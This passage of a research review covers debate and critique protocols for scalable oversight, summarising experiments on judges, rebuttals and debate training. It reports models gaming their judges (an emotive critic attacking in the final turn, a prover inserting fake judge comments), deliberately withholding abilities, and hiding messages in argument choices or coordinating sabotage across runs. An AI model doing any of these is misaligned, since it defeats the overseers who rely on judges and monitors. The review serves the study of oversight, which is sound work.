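The verifier then serves as the judge for a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work. If the output is formatted correctly, the model's reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. The self-assessment scores high if its grade matches the verifier's and it reports no false flaws. For a proof that deserves 0.5, the model gets 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 if it reports the flaws accurately, and 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 if it rates the proof perfect. For a worthless proof, it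 gets 0.24 if it rates the proof worthless and nothing if it rates it perfect.

As the proofs improve, their remaining errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling of these examples. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the meta-verifier repeatedly checks each analysis that reports a flaw. An analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If the checks confirm no flaws, the proof gets a score of 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in the team's quality checks.

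This applies the reading rule with a model in place of the human judge, and it has the same weakness. Suppose each analysis independently has a 5% chance of spotting a particular flaw. With 64 analyses, the number the team used for each proof in its most intensive searches, the chance that at least one spots the flaw is 96%. If each analysis has a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one spots it is 6%. The flawed proof would then usually get a label of 1, and the next verifier would be trained to accept similar proofs.

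The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The loop can produce a strong prover, but it is unknown how much the meta-verifier contributed, because the team didn't compare this prover with one trained without it.

Li and colleagues call this training debate-like, and the resemblance is partial. The verifier loses reward when the meta-verifier exposes a false critique, an incentive that plain recursive critique lacks. But the meta-verifier is rewarded for agreeing with experts rather than for defeating the verifier, and no further critic is rewarded for exposing the meta-verifier's mistakes. The quality of the check therefore depends on the experts' ratings and what the meta-verifier learned from them.

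### Other ways to reward a critic's critic

Two other methods also use human critiques to train the checker, here for reward models that compare two responses. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model receives a reward of 1 for preferring the right response, plus a bonus if a second model predicts that its critique is close to what a person would write. A correct choice with an invented reason therefore still receives 1, whereas the multiplication in *DeepSeekMath-V2* would reduce the reward to zero. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a checker that lists the key points a critique of the two responses should contain, then tests whether the critique covers them accurately. This penalises omissions as well as false claims, but only if the list is complete.

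*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) prompts a model, with no extra training, to play two graders of a proof, one who checks the logic line by line and one who looks at the overall strategy. The model then challenges each point the graders raise and revises the critique.

Other designs, such as *RLAC* (2025), train the critic and the answering model as opponents. The critic names a requirement that an answer probably violates, and an external validator checks whether it does. Both models are then trained on the result. This works well when a reliable validator exists, for example when a program can test the requirement.

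*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) uses false critiques to train a model. A misleading critic invents an error in a correct solution and wins if the model abandons its answer, while a helpful critic points out the error in a wrong solution. The model isn't told which critic it is facing, so it has to check the criticism itself. However, the developer has to know the correct answer to assign the right critic.

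None of these methods trains a second-level critic whose gain is exactly the first critic's loss. Such a critic would search hard for false critiques, but it would gain just as much by making the judge reject a true one. The judge or a third critic with the opposite incentive would then have to check its objections too.

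## Do rebuttals help a judge more than a single critique?

The simplest check on a false critique is to let the criticised model answer it. Most debate rules include these rebuttals, although every extra round gives the judge more to read. But in experiments with models that were prompted to follow the rules and not trained to debate, rebuttals have hardly changed the judge's verdicts, and a single critique has done about as well.

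### Hidden and visible evidence

Early results on debate between models depended heavily on what the judge could see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) mostly used questions from QuALITY and hid the passage from the judge. The debaters could quote the passage, so their debate gave the judge evidence it would otherwise have lacked, and the judge's accuracy improved.

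*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) widened the test to nine sets of questions. When the judge couldn't see the source text, debate beat both consultancy and the judge's own guess, except with the weakest judge. Giving the judge the text worked better still. On questions about maths, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden, debate again beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate.

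Some of the early success therefore came from passing evidence to the judge, which is a different skill from helping the judge assess reasoning already in view.

Kenton and colleagues also shortened their debates from three rounds to one. Because both debaters wrote at the same time, a single round contained no replies, but accuracy didn't change significantly. Letting one debater read and answer the other's argument within each round made no clear difference either. The researchers called the result for shorter debates a mildly negative sign, but thought trained debaters might learn to use later rounds better.

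### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues examined the harder case, in which the judge sees both the problem and the answer. One model, the proposer, writes an answer, and another, the critic, reviews it and agrees or disagrees. Both then write statements simultaneously in each of two rounds, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the answer is correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend a position it considers false, and both can win, for example when the critic agrees with a correct answer.

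The baseline was a version of consultancy in which the proposer argues for its own answer instead of an assigned one, which makes the comparison fairer than usual.

The questions were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The programming problems have hidden tests that show whether a program works. In each puzzle, the model has to work out a rule from a few example grids and produce the exact grid that follows from it.

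The researchers scored the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for approvals and one for rejections. The approval score combines the share of approved answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge approves, and it is low if either share is low. The rejection score is calculated the same way from rejected and incorrect answers. If 75% of answers are correct and a judge approves everything, its accuracy is 75%, but it scores 86 for approvals and zero for rejections, so its macro-F1 is only 43 out of 100.

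The table shows the five pairings. The solve rates are the percentages of problems each model solved alone. The next two columns give gains in macro-F1 points. "Full debate" is the gain over consultancy, and "critique only" is the gain over showing the judge only the answer. The last column gives the percentage of verdicts that were the same with and without rebuttals.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Solve rates | Full debate | Critique only | Same verdict |
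|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7, 65.2 | +14.0 | +18.5 | 96.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5, 12.5 | +14.0 | +17.7 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5, 28.8 | +15.7 | +14.0 | 94.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7, 59.0 | +1.4 | −1.6 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2, 52.0 | −0.2 | +2.3 | 86.6 |

Debate clearly helped in the top three pairings. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate. They found no effect in the other two pairings, but the samples were too small to rule out a gain of three to five points.

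Most of debate's benefit came from catching wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, switching from consultancy to debate reduced the share of questions on which the judge approved a wrong answer from 16.0% to 8.7%, from 18.3% to 8.3%, and from 27.7% to 18.5%. The judge rejected correct answers about as often under both protocols. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful for training, because approving a wrong answer rewards flawed work, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

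### Taking the rebuttals away

In the ablation, the judge saw only the answer and the critic's first assessment. Its macro-F1 did not differ significantly from its score in a full debate in any of the three successful pairings. For the larger Qwen pairing, macro-F1 was 84.6 without rebuttals and 83.3 with them.

On the programming problems, the researchers also tried two consultants who each wrote and defended an answer without seeing the other's. This made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse, so the critique didn't help merely by giving the judge more to read.

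One of the programming problems shows how a critic can help a judge. The task is to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted any total at least as large as the number of points. When the judge saw the answer alone, it traced the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, then approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the smallest possible total is one less than twice the number of points. The judge then ran a test that neither debater had run, with three points and a total of 3, found that the tree's actual total was 5, and rejected the program.

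### When does a critic help?

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. One is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. The critic was better in the successful pairings, and the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. All the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone didn't predict where debate would help.

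The judge also has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. The researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the successful pairings, judges did so in 78–100% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge checked 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% with one. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.

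In one of the gpt-oss debates, a program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to that input. The judge wrongly claimed in a table that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The two conditions are in tension because a critic can help most when it is much more capable than the judge, but a much weaker judge may be unable to check the critique. A strong judge needs a critic less. When the researchers replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the same 122-billion-parameter model that was debating, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. When they also used the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

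Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pairing, so we can't tell from these results which one matters more. The estimates of how often judges checked come from one reviewing model's labels, which no person had verified. There were no human judges, and nobody trained the models on the verdicts.

Another limit is that a program could mark every answer in these tasks. Elasky and colleagues want to use debate for work such as experimental design, where no such program exists, and they leave open whether the result will carry over. Automatic marking can also be wrong. Debates on an older programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, exposed problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks, including tests that reject valid programs. With such tests, a critic can truthfully object that a program will fail, even though it does what the task asks.

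### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues showed the same debates to people and models. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true claim was that the United States banned it, and the false one was that the government funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

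Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the claims over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Judges picked a claim before and after reading the debate. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. For comparison, other judges questioned a single consultant.

The study included 507 people, each of whom took part in only one session. The table gives their accuracy in per cent:

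| Condition | Before | After the debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6 | 58.4 | |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 43.1 | 62.5 | |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

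For single judges, the debate group's rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower, worse than random guessing, so part of its improvement may be regression to the mean. With 92 and 80 people in the two groups, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

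After a debate, 19 people switched from the false claim to the true one and only 4 switched the other way. After a consultancy, which has no opponent, 16 switched to the true claim and 18 to the false one. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. An opponent seems to protect people from one-sided persuasion. Carro and colleagues didn't test shorter debates, so their results don't show whether people needed the rebuttals or only the opposing case.

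The results for models were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Three other commercial models barely changed or rose slightly. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The commercial models ended up between 79% and 96%, far above the human judges, so these figures don't mean that people are better judges. The models probably did better because they had learned many of the facts in training, so a debate could add little.

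Carro and colleagues told some models to hold the false general belief so that they would have more to learn. Claude Sonnet 4 then started at 13.1% and fell to 8.1% after the debate. But the researchers had told it both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. They acknowledge that the models may have found these instructions contradictory, so the result may reflect how the model followed instructions more than how it judged the arguments.

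### Panels of several judges

Majority voting produced the highest accuracy among the human judges. The researchers combined the judges' answers afterwards, in groups of three people who had read the same debate but never met. Accuracy improved by about 13 points for individuals and by 19 points with a majority vote.

Weighting votes by confidence helped slightly more, which fits the finding that people who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Across the single-judge debates and the discussion groups, 61.3% of judgements after the debate were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgements were that confident.

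After reading the debate, groups of two to four people discussed it for three to ten minutes, which barely changed their accuracy (63.0% before, 62.2% after). Talking to two models instead raised accuracy by three points, but that could also have been due to chance.

In the model panels, the researchers gave a narrow majority of judges either the true or the false general belief. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 gained about three points by voting, which wasn't significant. When such a panel had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Outnumbered judges tended to give in, whether or not they were right.

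Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Discussion did help when the seven judges were a mix of different models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in these mixed panels also had different assigned personalities, so the benefit may not have come from the mix of models. But the results suggest extra judges are most useful when they make different mistakes and don't pressure each other to agree.

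### Experts who may change their minds

In all these debates between assigned claims, one side had to keep defending a falsehood. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Two expert models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument, looks for the crux (the premise or step on which the disagreement depends), and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

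The July 2026 study used 620 difficult academic questions on which two experts had given different answers and one was right. In the debate condition, each expert had to defend its original answer for five rounds. In another condition, the judge read five turns of argument from each expert, written without any contact between them. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three sets of questions and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B:

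| Experts | Weaker expert | Stronger expert | Judge alone | Separate arguments | Debate | Joint resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.6 | 64.4 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 35.1 | 64.9 | 19.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 |
| Average | 35.4 | 64.6 | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

Joint resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average and did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, questions and judge. It did better in 11 of the 12 when Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each expert was right about half the time.

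Debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers at random, and worse than showing the judge two separate arguments. Here, too, replies didn't help the judge, at least when neither expert could concede. Joint resolution lost its advantage with stronger judges, who were slightly more accurate after a debate.

The judge contributed very little to joint resolution. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the experts reached agreement in 607 of the 619 completed cases, and the judge accepted 605 of those agreements. The accuracy figures imply that 229 of its verdicts were wrong. In at least 215 of these, the judge accepted an agreement on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. If the judge had known which expert was stronger, it would have done slightly better overall by always siding with that expert.

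### What is lost without an opponent

Joint resolution is more vulnerable than debate to dishonest experts because, like plain recursive critique, it lacks debate's incentive to expose errors. The expert with the right answer may abandon it, and neither expert gains by holding out. Jiang and colleagues, however, assume that the experts are honest and say that dishonest ones would make the two protocols similarly vulnerable. Their study also excluded every question on which the experts started with the same wrong answer, so it didn't test what happens when they share a mistake.

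In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic is also free to agree with the proposer, and its most common error was endorsing a wrong answer. It did this on 7–20% of all questions, depending on the pairing. In most of the cases the researchers reviewed, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer only within that framing.

Kenton and colleagues tried a compromise in which one model chose its answer and another had to oppose it. Judges noticed wrong answers much more often than they did without an opponent, but they were slightly less accurate when the answer was right, because the opponent had to attack correct answers too.

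### Rebuttals as a deterrent

In theory, rebuttals matter because they affect which critiques a model learns to write. Suppose a critic is reviewing a correct answer and earns a point when the judge's verdict matches its own assessment. If the critic agrees with the answer, the judge approves it 90% of the time. If the critic invents a flaw and nobody replies, the judge rejects the answer 95% of the time, so inventing a flaw earns slightly more points on average. If a rebuttal lowers the rejection rate to 30%, the critic earns many more points by being honest.

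Tests with prompted models can't detect whether rebuttals discourage critics from making false objections. The critics in these tests hadn't learned from earlier verdicts whether false objections succeed, so removing the rebuttals gave them no reason to behave differently. The tests show only whether rebuttals help a judge after the critique has been written.

In four of the five pairings, there was also little for a rebuttal to correct, because the critics wrongly objected to a correct answer on only 0.8–3.5% of questions. In the smaller Qwen pairing, the rate was 10.7%, and rebuttals did change verdicts. With them, the judge rejected fewer correct answers (74, down from 113) but approved more wrong ones (147, up from 110).

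Rebuttals corrected almost exactly as many of the judge's errors as they introduced, so the overall score didn't change. But the judge had rejected about twice as many wrong answers as correct ones before it saw any rebuttals. On balance, rebuttals rescued about a third of the rejected correct answers and a sixth of the rejected wrong ones. They were therefore more likely to overturn a mistaken rejection than a justified one, as deterrence requires, although a proposer with a wrong answer could still get the rejection reversed fairly often.

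The critics didn't always drop an objection after a good rebuttal. In one programming debate, a critic traced a correct program but left out a step that lowers a counter, and concluded that the program gave the wrong result. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the faulty trace. A critic trained on the judge's verdicts would learn to avoid such objections only if the judge could tell that the proposer was right.

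If rebuttals deterred critics from making false objections, they might look just as unimportant in an ablation on trained models. Critics who expected a good rebuttal to every false objection would make few of them, so removing the rebuttals from finished debates would change few verdicts. The value of rebuttals would show only if training continued without them and false objections became more common.

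## Does honesty still pay when models are trained to win?

The completeness theorems show that an honest strategy can win, but a developer gets an honest model only if training also finds that strategy and keeps to it. The two models may never settle into the equilibrium a theorem describes, or may hardly learn at all, as in Guan and Hou's attempt at prover-estimator debate. They may never try the honest strategy, so training can't reinforce it. Or they may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses because doing so brings more reward than honesty, a problem researchers call judge hacking.

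*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave the first evidence that training debaters to win can make a judge more accurate. The debaters argued about QuALITY passages, and the judge could see only the parts they quoted. Each debater defended an assigned answer, so the study couldn't show whether a model that chooses its own answers learns to choose the right ones.

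### Better solutions and worse critiques

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which the debater chooses its own answer. A proposer solved competition maths problems and a critic attacked the solutions. Both were copies of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer version, the proposer replied to the critique and the critic gave a final response. For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer with the same judge but no critic, and another directly on the correct answers.

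Accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate scored between the two comparison runs. With a copy of the Qwen model as judge, the runs were hard to tell apart, probably because this judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly from the start.

The critic learned to exploit the judge. In the longer version with the Llama judge, verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic condemned every solution in strong, emotive language. It also learned to agree with the proposer at first, then attack the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

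The proposer could still improve because training compared its solutions with each other. Each problem had eight debates, and training measured the proposer's reward in each against its average for that problem. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. Most correct solutions lose, but they score better on average than wrong ones, so training favours them. If the judge rejected all eight solutions, the proposer would learn nothing from that problem.

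The stronger judge slowed the critic's exploitation but didn't stop it. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They tested neither idea. They describe the gains as signs of life. Their results come from one run per setting, and they put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the proposer trained alone.

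### An opponent keeps the judge useful for longer

A larger experiment at Google DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Alice, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, solved competition-style maths problems. Bob, the same model with a different prompt, criticised her solutions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then voted eight times on whether her final answer was correct. Alice's reward was her share of the votes, and Bob's was the rest.

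When Alice trained without Bob, her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while her reward kept rising. She had learned to add fake comments attributed to the judge or to Bob. By 30% of the way through training she did this about 90% of the time, and by 60% she did it almost always. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues care more about the stability than the two extra points because, on a task without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

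Some of this stability could come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained Alice. But when the researchers matched earlier and later versions of the players against each other, neither player seemed to improve much after about 40% of the training, so debate probably did more than delay the decline.

### Nothing to gain from an honest critique

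Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. In early runs without a length limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit his critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also left him less room to explain a subtle error. He still learned to quibble about the wording of problems, and by the end he rarely conceded. This happened whether the researchers prompted him to put the truth first or to argue against Alice.

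Under these rules, Bob has no honest way to win when Alice is right. In the 2018 proposal, he could have given the same answer as Alice, but here he loses votes by agreeing with her. Allowing draws didn't solve the problem, since early debates with draws did no better than training Alice alone.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accept that Bob may lie. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues the case as strongly as possible, whatever the facts. After training, a developer would keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's critiques matter only for their effect on that answer. Improving that answer is a reasonable goal, but narrower than training honest debaters. Because one model plays both roles, the developer also has to hope that it doesn't carry Bob's habits into its work as Alice.

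The experiment also tested whether rebuttals deter false objections. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. When Alice could reply, the weaker judge's verdicts became more reliable, and her accuracy nearly matched what she had achieved with the stronger judge. Rebuttals brought no benefit with the stronger judge. They also didn't make Bob more honest. His critiques stayed much the same, and Alice answered with capital letters and accusations of her own.

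It is also unclear how much the critic needs to learn. In early tests by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a fixed critic did no better than training Alice alone, so they consider it essential to train both sides together. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* found no such need. Instead of training models, it sampled many answers and critiques and selected those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting answers without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, and selecting the strongest critiques as well made no detectable difference. These results don't settle the disagreement, because the main tests used 28 questions and this selection method can't produce habits that a critic would learn only over thousands of debates.

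### Strategies that training never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that a model tries. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates per training step, or about 51,000 in 100 steps. If a model used an honest but difficult strategy once in 10,000 debates, the strategy would appear about five times in those 100 steps. At a rate of once in a million, there would be only a 5% chance of it appearing at all.

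A model might also avoid a strategy deliberately, which researchers call exploration hacking. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version by telling Alice to give wrong answers. At first Alice did, sometimes writing that the answers were supposed to be wrong. With training, Alice stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. But a prompt is much easier to override than a goal a model has learned. In experiments by Brown, Kirch and colleagues, weaker judges and longer debates slowed the recovery of abilities that models were withholding.

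A critic can also get little reward for knowing the truth. In another test, the DeepMind team used the correct answers to train Bob against a fixed Alice, and he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that it changed its verdict too rarely.

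### What a developer would have to show

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets out the whole argument from debate training to a safe system. Their research agent works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, and then the developer resets the datacentre. The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
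2. Near such an equilibrium, only a small share of the agent's answers are wrong.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use, because training continues.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The first claim requires evidence that the agent isn't holding back strategies that would earn more reward. One idea is to sample many attempts from a trusted model, keep the best, and use their reward as the minimum the trained agent should reach. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to robustly guarantee that the agent isn't holding back.

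They support the second claim by imagining a process in which the debaters write out every argument and counterargument, and judges assess every branch. They assume this process would usually find the truth, and they need a proof that debate reaches the same conclusions with a fraction of the work. Obfuscated arguments would break the proof, because a single debate can miss a flaw that the full process would expose. The sketch therefore depends on a protocol that works despite obfuscation, such as prover-estimator debate.

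For the third claim, the developer keeps running debates about the agent's actions and retrains the agent at regular intervals. The finished paper gets a stricter check, in which it must pass every one of several debates.

The fourth claim limits the argument to low-stakes settings. The harm from the worst single decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, has to be small compared with what is at stake. The argument doesn't cover an agent that could cause a disaster with one command, because retraining would come too late.

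Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and sabotaging the paper takes at least 30 bad ones. If 1% of steps are bad and the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is below one in a million. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and badly at every step of the hundredth has the same average error rate. Frequent retraining and resets make it harder for an agent to concentrate its errors in this way, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that agents in separate runs might coordinate without communicating, because they are all the same model.

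They don't think current techniques support a strong safety case. A year later, three of the four co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which casts more doubt on this use of debate. It argues that existing oversight protocols may fail on research tasks because none has a good way to combine correlated evidence. Even without deliberate sabotage, an agent could then produce a convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessment.

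### Mistakes that judges share

Random mistakes by judges should largely cancel out over many debates, but systematic mistakes don't, and debaters will learn to exploit them during training. If nearly everyone finds a false claim convincing, adding more judges won't help.

Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describe human judgement as an oracle that gives each question a probability distribution over answers. The theory of debate assumes that this oracle is safe when combined with the verification procedure that queries it. Asking the same question often enough can deal with noise, but it doesn't reveal errors that people make consistently. As a partial remedy, Hilton and Irving look for a stronger protocol that still works if a small fraction ε of human answers are wrong and nobody knows which ones.

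People can misjudge a much larger share of debates than of the leaves in an argument tree. Suppose they misjudge 100 of the 10,000 leaves. A random path through the tree ends at one of these leaves 1% of the time, but a debater who knows people's biases can steer towards them every time, raising the error rate across debates to 100%.

Stable arguments help to some extent. In the earlier example with 66 of 99 subclaims true at every level, checking the whole tree would still give the right answer if people misjudged fewer than about 0.5% of the leaves. Drawing subclaims at random would also stop Bob from steering towards the misjudged ones, but Alice could still write subclaims on topics people get wrong.

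Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased. Blocking would need limits, because a dishonest debater would want to block the question that exposes its lie. Juries are another option. Carro and colleagues cite an argument by Voudouris and colleagues that diverse juries could make judges harder to exploit. But when Carro and colleagues tested majority voting among copies of a single model, it preserved an error that most of the copies shared.

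### Choices that the reward ignores

Even if every subclaim is true and every verdict correct, a debater can choose among many acceptable arguments. If it has eight equally good ways to split each claim, each choice can carry three bits of information, and choices across four levels can carry twelve. Another copy of the model could read these choices as a message, while the judge would see only a sound argument. This channel requires no errors, unlike a similar one that Holland and colleagues found in the small errors that cross-examination tolerates.

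A research agent could mislead its readers by reporting only true findings but choosing the ones that lead them towards a bad decision. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debating whether a paper contains false claims may miss this. Debating each of the agent's actions helps somewhat, but choices that are harmless individually can cause harm in combination. Pfau and Irving, two of Buhl's co-authors, have worked on this problem under the name "unexploitable search".

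Prover-estimator debate and the sampling protocol both have this problem too, because the first debater writes the subclaims. A partial defence would be to have that debater propose several ways of splitting the claim, with one then picked at random. This would remove any message carried by the debater's choice of split, but not a message that appears in every split.

### Winning without answering the question

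According to a more far-reaching argument, made on the Alignment Forum in 2021, debaters who play optimally before a human judge may not answer the question at all. This could happen under the 2018 rules, which reward the most true and useful information. If the question is about tomorrow's weather and one debater describes a cure for a disease, a judge who follows the rules may well choose that debater. The opponent's best reply might then be to offer something even more valuable instead of a forecast.

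The simplest reply is to have the judge decide only whether the answer is correct. The opponent can then point out that a cure doesn't answer a request for a forecast. Kenton and colleagues used a rule of this kind and also penalised Alice if she left out a final answer in the required format. Such rules work well when a question has a short, definite answer. For an open-ended request, such as planning a research project, the judge can't ignore usefulness because it is part of what makes an answer good.

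Even a narrow rule works only if the judge sticks to it. When Alice trained alone, one trick she learned was to declare the problem flawed, and the judge often rewarded her for it. She still did this occasionally with Bob as her opponent.

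## How much judging does each design save?

Wells and colleagues ran about 51,000 debates in 100 training steps, and a model judged every one. People could judge only a small fraction of that number, so researchers look for protocols that need less judging. The amount of judging can be measured in four ways: the bits of the transcript the judge reads, the questions put to human judgement, the minutes a person spends, or the number of debates someone has to judge before training gets a usable signal. A design can do very well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a judge might read only 23 bits to answer one question, but need half an hour to understand it and have thousands more debates to judge.

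### Checking one step out of a million

*Debate is efficient with your time* introduced debate query complexity, the number of bits a judge must read, from the transcript or the question itself, to be sure of reaching the right verdict. The transcript can be any length because only the bits the judge reads count.

The main method is the shorter form of cross-examination. Suppose a computation of s steps settles a yes-or-no question. Each step applies a simple logical operation, such as AND or OR, to two earlier values, and everyone knows in advance which operation and which values it uses. Alice argues for no, and Bob argues for yes.

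1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob gives the number of one step.
3. The judge reads that number, Alice's value for the step and the two values it depends on. Bob wins if Alice's value doesn't follow from those two, or if he chose the last step and she wrote "yes" there. Otherwise, Alice wins.

If the answer is no, an honest Alice writes a correct record that ends in "no". Every step passes the check, so Bob loses whichever one he chooses. If the answer is yes and Alice writes "yes" at the last step, Bob wins by choosing that step. If she writes "no" instead, the record contains at least one wrong value. The first wrong value can't follow from the two values it depends on, because those are correct, so Bob wins by pointing to it.

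In a computation of s steps, the step number takes up log₂(s) bits, and the judge reads three more bits to check the step, for a total of log₂(s) + 3. For a computation of 1,048,576 (2^20) steps, the judge reads 23 bits. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit.

The debaters can sometimes do without the long record. They start from the last step and take turns choosing which of the current step's two inputs to trace back, until they reach one bit of the original question. The judge reads the whole path and that bit. If the computation combines 1,048,576 bits in pairs, like a knockout tournament, the path has 20 choices and the judge reads 21 bits. But if each step depends on the one before, the path could be a million steps long, and the written record is far better.

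### Logarithmic reading is enough for all of debate

The same method works for every problem that debate can decide. The debaters first argue in the ordinary way. Reading the transcript and working out who won would take the judge a polynomial number of steps, so Alice writes out those steps and Bob points to one of them. If there are a billion steps, the judge reads 33 bits.

*Debate is efficient with your time* proves that debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly when the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by letting the judge consult a limited set of notes that depend only on the question's length.

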